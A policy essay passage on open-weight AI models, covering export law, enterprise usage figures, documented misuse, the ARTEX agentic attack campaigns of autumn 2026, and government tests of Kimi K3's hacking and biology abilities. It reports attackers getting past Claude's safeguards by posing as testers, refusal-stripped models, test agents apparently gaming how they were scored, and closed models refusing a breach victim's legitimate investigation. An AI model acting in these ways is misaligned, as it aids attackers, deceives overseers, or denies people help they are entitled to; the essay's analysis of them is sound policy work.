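Export law fits secret weights much better than it fits a model's answers, because the weights are the technology itself, and a company that sends them abroad has plainly exported something. Publishing the weights takes them outside the regulations, because BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software that is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The exclusion exists partly to protect free access to information and partly because a licence requirement can't make public information secret again. But BIS already makes an exception for certain files that let a machine produce gun parts, and it could try to write another for model weights.

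The only American export rule written for model weights also exempted published weights. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule created an entry on the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the rule exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a model achieves little if people can download a better one. Each stronger open release could therefore have removed some closed models from the rule's coverage.

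Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime, so no company had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

### The control points that remain

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is advanced AI chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. This affects companies that need thousands of chips to train a large model or serve it to the public, but hardly affects someone who only wants to run a finished model. Even the strict rule of January 2025 had an exception for small orders, under which a buyer in most countries outside China could have imported the equivalent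 of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without an individual licence. That many chips have enough memory for dozens of copies of Kimi K3.

Companies can also get around chip controls. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites credible reports that Chinese companies bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Huawei also makes its own AI chips. BIS declared in May 2025 that using them anywhere in the world violates American export controls, but a company inside China can mostly ignore that. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the controls failed, because Chinese models caught up while the controls were in force. The controls didn't stop Chinese developers, but the gap might have closed faster without them.

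A government can require cloud companies, which rent out chips, to check their customers. The 2025 rule told American providers to be wary of the US subsidiaries of certain foreign companies when those subsidiaries wanted to train a model above the threshold. Such checks cover people who need a large server and can't buy one, but not customers of foreign clouds or anyone with their own hardware. A provider that rents out a bare machine usually can't see which model is running on it, while a company that sells access to a particular model sees the requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies selling such access are often the best placed to deal with misuse, which is probably right for large models.

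A government could also order a hosting platform such as Hugging Face to remove a model, which would stop people who rely on the easiest way to get it. The order wouldn't affect existing copies or platforms in other countries, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China. According to Lawfare, officials in Washington have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

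Governments can use procurement rules to restrict which models their agencies and contractors use, even if nobody can recall those models. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and its partners then had to stop using Anthropic's products. A ministry could also forbid its contractors to run GLM-5.2, even on their own servers, and send auditors to check. But procurement rules have no direct effect on people who don't sell to the government.

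Liability reaches a wider group of companies. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is still responsible for defects. If a company put GLM-5.2 into a medical device and the device injured a patient, the patient could sue the company. The company would have trouble recovering the money from Z.ai, because the MIT licence disclaims liability. Lawsuits have little effect on people who are anonymous or have no money.

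Some writers also want developers to have legal duties. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans but argues that companies should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, whether or not they publish the weights. Developers of open models have to do most of that work before publication.

A government can also punish people who misuse a model. Fraud is a crime whichever model the fraudster used, and prosecutors don't have to prove which one it was. But punishment comes after the harm, and it only reaches people the police can identify and arrest, which excludes most criminals who operate from uncooperative countries. Open models also make investigation harder, because if a suspect ran the model on their own computer, the only record of its use may be there.

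### Would a ban on downloading work?

A government that made it illegal to download GLM-5.2 would find the ban hard to enforce. The file is 1.51 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second home connection. An internet provider would notice a large encrypted transfer but couldn't easily tell it from a backup of someone's files. People could also share the model on hard drives, or fine-tune it and give it a new name. Enforcing export controls on open models would require platforms to check the identity of everyone who downloads one. According to an article in Just Security, this would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

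A ban could still change what most organisations use, because they obey the law even when nobody is likely to catch them. Commerce addressed the June order to Anthropic alone, but it also affected Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every internal tool that might call on the models, including overlooked automatic routing, and to record when access stopped and which model they used instead. A bank would probably take the same steps with a banned open model, and American hosts would drop it.

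That would affect a lot of lawful use. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models by mid-2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so the share elsewhere is probably lower.

The ban would also stop some misuse, because petty criminals without their own servers depend on the same hosts. It would barely affect a well-funded group with its own hardware, but a company's security team might lose a tool it uses to find flaws in the company's software. Users in other countries could carry on as before. If the US government instead shut down the development of American open models, much of the world would build on Chinese ones, according to another article in Just Security.

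## Who uses open models, and for what?

Most measurable use of open models passes through commercial services, and much of it is ordinary work such as programming and document review. Criminals, propagandists and armies use the same models. They are probably a tiny minority of users, though nobody can count them, and they may still matter a lot if each can do enough damage.

### What companies run

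In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, announced an in-house model for reviewing documents, adapted from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. It had previously used Anthropic's Claude for this work. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) also describes Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Harvey trained Kimi K3 further and reported that the result beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey sells the product, so its comparison calls for some caution, but it had previously built only on closed models and had little reason to switch to a worse one.

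Price is a large part of open models' appeal. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, an advocate's account from the Open Source Initiative, gives privacy, auditing and the ability to change the model as other reasons to use them.

Several companies run gateways that pass customers' requests to the models they choose, which lets the companies see how much traffic goes to open models. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens over twelve months. The web-hosting company Vercel publishes monthly figures in its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports the August result. The data-software company Databricks uses data from more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026), and *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) gives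 the open-weight share. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, counts businesses instead of tokens.

| Measured by | What the figure counts | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Open-weight share of tokens | 31% (week of 1 December 2025) | 78% (week of 23 November 2026) | OpenRouter |
| Vercel | Open-weight share of tokens | 11% (April 2026) | 56% (August 2026) | Vercel, Kitson |
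| Databricks | Open-weight share of tokens | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) | Blake |
| Ramp | Share of AI-buying businesses that pay for a platform serving open and Chinese models | 4.5% (January 2026) | 6.1% (July 2026) | Nolan |

The token figures are so much higher than Ramp's partly because one company running agents all day can use more tokens than thousands of people typing questions. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. On OpenRouter, accounts that behaved like agents made 21% of the requests in November but sent 79% of the tokens. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money spent there, which implies that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for them as for open ones. At Vercel in July, open-weight models handled 36% of tokens, and Vercel put their share of spending at nearly 9%. About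 one in eight of Vercel's enterprise gateway customers had an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

The growth is nonetheless real. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers Nagle and Yue found closed models had close to 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running models, and its customers tend to prefer open ones. Ramp's figure is probably a better guide to how many American companies had changed their habits by the summer, although it misses companies that run models on their own hardware.

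### Hobbyists, researchers and the trouble with downloads

Downloads reach a wider public than the gateways do. Hugging Face (2026) reports 13 million users and verified accounts for more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced the weekly downloads of 851,000 models. They found that independent developers made the models behind 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of these developers compress large models to fit smaller machines, or fine-tune them and publish the result.

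Some people use open models for play. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter traffic that covers open and closed models together, found that roleplay and programming were among the main uses. Role-playing games made up 58% of the roleplay. Scientists use open models for protein folding and drug discovery, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published its own, Boltz-1, along with its training data. Public bodies can fine-tune an open model on local records under their own country's laws.

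Qwen has the largest download figures. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from China's trade-promotion council, reports about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. It gives Qwen's all-time total across all platforms as 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports the same 3 billion as a six-month count, which is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face figure.

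Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's file, as Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report*, so download counts don't show how many people use a model. An automated software test that fetches a small model every hour adds 24 downloads a day, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one. Automated requests inflate the counts most for small models, and models with fewer than ten billion parameters make up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trends hold despite these problems, because other usage data show the same trends. That is a fair defence of using downloads to rank model families, but not of using them to estimate the number of users.

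Outsiders cannot see what people do with a model on a private machine. A developer of a closed model can at least count the accounts it bans for fraud and compare them with the total, but no one has either number for private copies of open models. Evidence of misuse comes from police investigations, leaked documents, published papers and the mistakes of the people involved, so it almost certainly under-represents careful users.

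### Fraud, abuse imagery, propaganda and military use

In a well-documented case from early 2024, fraudsters used deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people, to steal about $25 million from the British engineering company Arup. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers to the fraudsters. Nobody has publicly established which model made the fakes. This is common in fraud cases because the victim sees only the finished video or message, which rarely shows what produced it.

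The evidence that offenders use open models is much clearer for child sexual abuse imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, counted 20,254 AI-generated images that users of one dark-web forum had posted in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 criminal under British law. Offenders relied mainly on Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights. Some fine-tuned it on pictures of real victims to make new images of the same children. They could do all of this offline, so no company could detect it.

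Closed image generators have caused harm of this kind too. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. This was far more than the forum's total, because Grok was popular and had weak safeguards. Governments could threaten xAI, and it restricted the feature within weeks, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

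CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, has used both closed and open models. In 2024 analysts at the security company Recorded Future found signs that it was rewriting real news articles with OpenAI's models, including instructions left in the published text. They reported that by 2025 it was running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. The US Treasury had imposed sanctions in December 2024 on a Moscow organisation linked to the network. The Treasury said that Russian military intelligence had paid for the organisation's AI server and at least 100 websites, and that the organisation had spread a doctored video about a vice-presidential candidate. Nobody has shown that the network changed an election result. It began without open models, but running them on its own servers protected it from having a provider close its account.

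ChatBIT is a Chinese military model built on an American one, Meta's Llama. In a June 2024 paper, researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, described fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted a system that could process intelligence and support operational decisions. Reuters reported on the paper that November but could not establish whether the army had used ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little more. A few days later, it allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. ChatBIT probably had little military value, since its base model was weak even for 2024. Other countries' armies could now fine-tune Kimi K3 in the same way.

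There is less evidence of extremist groups using open models. By late 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online platforms deal with terrorist content, had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material from terrorist and violent extremist channels. It described the groups as still experimenting. A finished poster or translation doesn't usually show which model made it, so it's unclear from the archive how much the groups depend on open weights.

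Other people cause harm without intending to. In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on millions of posts from a message board known for racism and extremism. Kilcher let the model post on the board without telling users it was a machine, and also published the model. Kilcher presented this as an experiment that would start a debate. It did, but it also added machine-generated abuse to the board and gave anyone a tool for making more. Hugging Face restricted and later disabled access to the model.

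A hobbyist may remove a model's refusals so that it will write a violent scene for a novel, and see no harm in sharing the modified version. A fraudster can then download it without having to remove the safeguards himself. Recorded Future found that CopyCop was using uncensored models of this sort.

### The arithmetic of rare bad actors

A rough sum shows how much the rarity of malicious users should reassure a government:

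expected harm = number of users × share who are malicious × chance that one succeeds × damage

Suppose a model has 10 million users in a year and one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, is malicious. The invented figures below show how the answer depends on what those 100 people can do.

| | Scam | Large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
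| Damage from one success | $5,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected harm | $250,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm per user of the model | 2.5 cents | $100 |

Suppose that each user gains $20 a year, perhaps by paying less than a closed model would cost. The total benefit is about $200 million, and losses from the scams offset about an eighth of 1% of that. Even if every scammer made 1,000 attempts and succeeded in 1% of them, the loss would be only $5 million. The large attack, by contrast, has an expected cost of five times the benefit. In both cases 99.999% of users are harmless, so knowing that most users are benign helps very little without knowing what harm the rest could do.

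Whether the expected harm from the large attack outweighs the benefit depends on the attack's chance of success. At 1 in 5,000 the two are equal, and at 1 in 10,000 the expected harm is half the benefit. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 for a kind of attack that has never happened, so people who agree about almost everything else can reach opposite conclusions about a release.

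Experience corrects these guesses slowly. If each of the 100 people independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding each year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The chance of five years without a successful attack would be about 61%, and the model would look safe during that time. The chances may not be independent, though, since an attacker who finds a working method can share it. Guesses about scams can be corrected much sooner because there are so many scams.

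The sum also overstates the harm of a release if it counts attacks that would have happened anyway. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Suppose the 100 people would have had a 9 in 10,000 chance without the new model and have a 10 in 10,000 chance with it. The release then adds only 1 in 10,000, or $100 million in expected harm, which is again less than the benefit. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, cite research suggesting that many harms come less from openness than from how available and capable AI is in general. Grok's images fit that view, but CopyCop's move to its own server fits it less well, because the network evidently saw some advantage in leaving closed models.

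Likewise, if people could get most of the $20 benefit from a cheap closed model, only the rest counts as a benefit of open models. Nagle and Yue calculated that if buyers had switched from closed models to open ones that were both better and cheaper, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%, saving about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. Most buyers hadn't switched, so this measures potential savings, and it extrapolates from OpenRouter's small and unusual group of customers. It suggests that the benefits of open models could run to billions of dollars a year. That is large compared with the losses from most fraud but small compared with the cost of a pandemic, which is why the possibility of biological misuse matters so much in this debate.

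Some benefits reduce the harm directly. If a bank uses an open model to recognise scam messages, all scammers become less likely to succeed, including those who use closed models or no AI at all.

The number of users and the possible damage also vary with the size of the model, so an average over all downloads would hide differences between groups of users. Millions of people can run a small, weaker model on a laptop, but few can run Kimi K3 privately. The private users who matter most for the large attack are therefore organised groups and states. There are far fewer than 10 million of them, but one in 100,000 would be much too low an estimate of the share who are malicious, and they are more likely to succeed than a lone amateur.

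The formula counts only malicious users, so it leaves out people like Kilcher. If one user in a thousand makes an honest mistake that costs someone $500, 10,000 such users together do $5 million of damage, twenty times as much as the scammers in the table. Most of these mistakes would also happen with closed models, though a closed model is easier to correct.

Money is a poor measure of some of the harm. A government can compare a company's fraud losses with other companies' savings, but few people would accept cheaper software as compensation for images of a child's abuse. A release also often benefits different people from those it hurts. For example, it can save a London law firm money on document review without benefiting the victim of a deepfake in another country.

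## Does open release make attacks on states easier?

Spies and criminals broke into government networks long before anyone published a language model. When attackers use an open model, they might have managed just as well with a closed one, or with no AI at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating a release's marginal risk. It has six steps:

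1. **Identify the threat.** Analysts specify who would attack, with what resources, and how they would use the model. A lone hacker and a foreign intelligence service would do different things with the same weights.
2. **Describe the risk that exists without open models.** Criminals already send fraudulent emails, for example.
3. **Describe the defences that exist without open models.** These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws.
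4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little. One that produces more illegal material than the police can investigate adds a lot.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** They may be able to use the same model.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions**, such as how fast models will improve.

The answer to the fourth step depends on what the open model is compared with. It may add a lot of risk compared with a web search but very little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around.

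Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They then applied the method to two threats. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. They judged it low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities because, as of February 2024, they knew of no case in which malicious users had done this with an open model.

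### The risk without open models

The threat here is that hackers break into the systems of a government office or an organisation that runs critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a hospital. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the agency had dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The agency believed that states were behind about 75% of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. These states have trained hackers and can buy or build their own tools, so open weights probably help small criminal groups more than they help states.

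Both kinds of attacker had automated tools before language models existed. Metasploit, a free program for testing a network's defences, is more than twenty years old. Closed models have helped attackers too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including government agencies. The group got around the safeguards by pretending to do security testing, but Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that people can also buy access to closed models whose safeguards someone has already bypassed.

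Existing defences are mostly routine. Organisations install security updates, limit what each account can do, watch for unusual traffic and pay outsiders who report flaws. They arrange these measures in layers, so an attacker who gets through one still faces the next. None of this depends on knowing which model an attacker used. An open model removes only the provider's ability to spot the attacker and close the account.

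### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many of the autumn's attacks involved ARTEX, an open-source program published in July 2026 for testing an organisation's defences. It directs a team of AI agents through a whole break-in, from looking for weak points to copying data out. It contains no model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, and that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

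In October, after reports of malicious use, the developer removed the code from GitHub, the main site for sharing software. By then other people had copies and modified versions, and someone was selling a commercial edition. In early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, according to the FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). This is good evidence that published attack code is hard to withdraw. The role of open weights is less clear, because most accounts of the attacks don't identify the model.

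The British warning of 24 November comes closest to a general answer. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed their low cost largely to the availability of programs like ARTEX "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These resellers sell unauthorised access to other people's hosted models. The agency didn't say how much open models contributed compared with resellers. It added that none of the weaknesses were new, that the attacks were noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

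Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show which models the attackers used. It also doesn't show how many separate attacks there were, since a break-in at one shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

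In its next warning, on 5 December, the FBI said that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), names ARTEX but ties none of the attacks to an open model. Its title uses "super intelligence" because a Trump administration executive order directs the agency to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The term doesn't mean that the attackers had superhuman AI. Skinner also notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they attacked.

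On 22 October, the European Commission detected an attack that disrupted its payroll, leave and medical reimbursement systems for more than ten days. Investigators reportedly identified the AI tool used as ARTEX. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes ARTEX as using commercial AI models. The security engineer Vehent (2026) writes in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the recent campaigns used mid-tier open-weight models. Both could be right about different attacks, since ARTEX can use either kind of model.

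The clearest evidence linking attacks on states to a named open-weight developer's model comes from CrowdStrike, a security company. It found that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI agents with a DeepSeek model against more than 200 organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike learned much of this because the attackers' server intermittently exposed its files and the agents' transcripts, a record that more careful attackers wouldn't leave.

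Even this case doesn't show that the group needed published weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, and a group linked to China may have had little reason to fear that a Chinese company would close its account. The weights would matter more to a criminal in a country where the provider cooperates with the police. Vehent argues that attackers who run open models themselves have escaped account closures, though stolen or resold access had already made closures less effective.

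So the judgement that Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024 needs revising. Attackers now use open models to break into government systems, which probably makes those attacks cheaper and harder to stop at the source. Nobody knows how many of the attacks would have failed without open weights. AI disruption of physical infrastructure is still mostly a forecast. The United States counts government offices and banks as critical infrastructure, so an attack on a "critical infrastructure sector" may involve only office computers. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

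### How well Kimi K3 can hack

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. In their first test, ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It gets credit for the stages it reaches in each attack. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking the month before, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

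The second test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

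One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 40%. But an attacker doesn't need a reliable model if attempts cost little. With a one-in-ten chance against each of 20 similar networks, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Real networks are in some ways harder to attack than the simulation, which has no staff watching for intruders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that its designers built in. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. Some local councils and small public bodies probably have networks like that, though a well-run national ministry shouldn't.

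The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from those models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 could therefore be more useful than a closed model to someone who can't get around the closed model's safeguards, even though K3 is weaker.

K3 is also no longer the best open model, and the UK institute had already found that open models were catching up in hacking during 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The tests have also become harder. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network, which contains no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

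### When closed models refuse to help the victim

People who think openness favours attackers point out that an attacker can remove a model's refusals and needs to find only one way in. The usual reply is that defenders can use the same model. The best-known example comes from a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

The intruder's AI agents uploaded a malicious dataset to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, used it to run code on one of the company's machines, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first sent the log to leading closed models for help reading it, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

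Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this took hours instead of days. The stolen credentials in the log also didn't have to leave the company's systems. A government office whose logs contained citizens' records would value that just as much.

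It later emerged that the closed models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable (Fortune, 2026), and that the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one. The agents were taking part in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, and the evaluator METR found that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how it was scored. So only the investigation depended on open weights, not the attack.

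The case supports giving defenders a model they can run themselves. It doesn't show that open release helps defenders more than attackers overall, and Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Closed providers could also check defenders' identities in advance and relax the filters for them, much as Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners. But a small public body that has never applied for such a programme might have trouble joining on the weekend of an attack. It may not own a server that can run GLM-5.2 either. Renting access from a hosting company would probably avoid the refusals, but the public body would then have to send the log to that company.

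David Sacks made a broader version of the argument when he wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sacks was campaigning against limits on models at the time, so the number deserves some caution, but the refusals are plausible. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that looking for vulnerabilities isn't necessarily misuse, which makes it hard for a provider to decide whom to block.

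Their low estimate of the risk also relied on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. But Hugging Face had worse access than its attacker, at least for a few hours.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

A simple model shows why access matters so much. Suppose a government's software contains 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders both use AI to look for them. Each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and defenders fix everything they find. The number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is then, on average:

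100 × p × (1 − p)

This number rises at first as the tools improve and then falls, because defenders with very good tools leave almost nothing to find. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes this general pattern, in which growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. The result changes if defenders install only some of the fixes. The last column below assumes they install 80%, so the formula becomes 100 × p × (1 − 0.8p).

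| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws left for attackers, all fixes installed | Flaws left for attackers, 80% of fixes installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

An office that is slow to update its systems gets little benefit from better tools. This fits an NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

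The number of flaws attackers can use also depends on who has the better tool. Suppose all fixes are installed, attackers have a tool that finds 90% of flaws, and defenders have one that finds only 50%. Attackers can then use 45 out of 100 flaws, compared with nine if both sides had the better tool. If defenders have the better tool and attackers the worse one, the number falls to five. Supporters of open release worry that attackers will have the better tool, while supporters of controlled access hope that defenders will. Giving defenders a new model some months before everyone else could give them this advantage, as long as they use the time to fix flaws.

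AI has sped up repairs. Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This doesn't contradict the agency's warning three weeks later, because the autumn's attackers mostly used old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. A software company can't fix those with an update, so somebody at each organisation has to find them.

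David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet reliable enough. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's server, while a hospital can't let its own agent crash a server when trying to protect patients' records.

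### What tests show about biological misuse

A disease outbreak could do far more damage than most cyberattacks, and the evidence on how much AI would help to cause one is harder to interpret. Much of the relevant information was public before language models existed. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, in which people with access to a language model did not find out significantly more than people with only the internet. They add that a lack of information may not be the main obstacle to causing an outbreak.

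OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-resourced attacker by fine-tuning the larger model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In both fields it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to release the weights.

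The gpt-oss study is close to what the fourth step of the marginal-risk method requires. It tests what an attacker could make of the model, which matters more than how the model behaves on release day. OpenAI was judging its own product, though outside experts reviewed its approach. The result is specific to mid-2025. That summer, OpenAI treated a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High risk in biology as a precaution, and Anthropic had already tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a similar danger. Open models have since overtaken those systems on general benchmarks, and their biological abilities have probably grown too, so the study is weak evidence about the risk from K3.1 Pro.

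Comparing each release with the models already available can also hide the cumulative increase in risk. If twelve successive releases each raise the chance of a successful attack by 10%, each increase looks minor, but together they roughly triple the chance (1.1¹² is about 3.1).

Written tests suggest that AI already has substantial knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) consists of difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored about 44%. Laboratory results have been weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 beginners were randomly assigned to do laboratory tasks with leading AI models or with the internet only. About 5% of the AI group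 completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial couldn't have detected a modest effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. It seems that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, and that written tests exaggerate how much the models helped in practice. The trial doesn't show what newer models could do for someone already trained.

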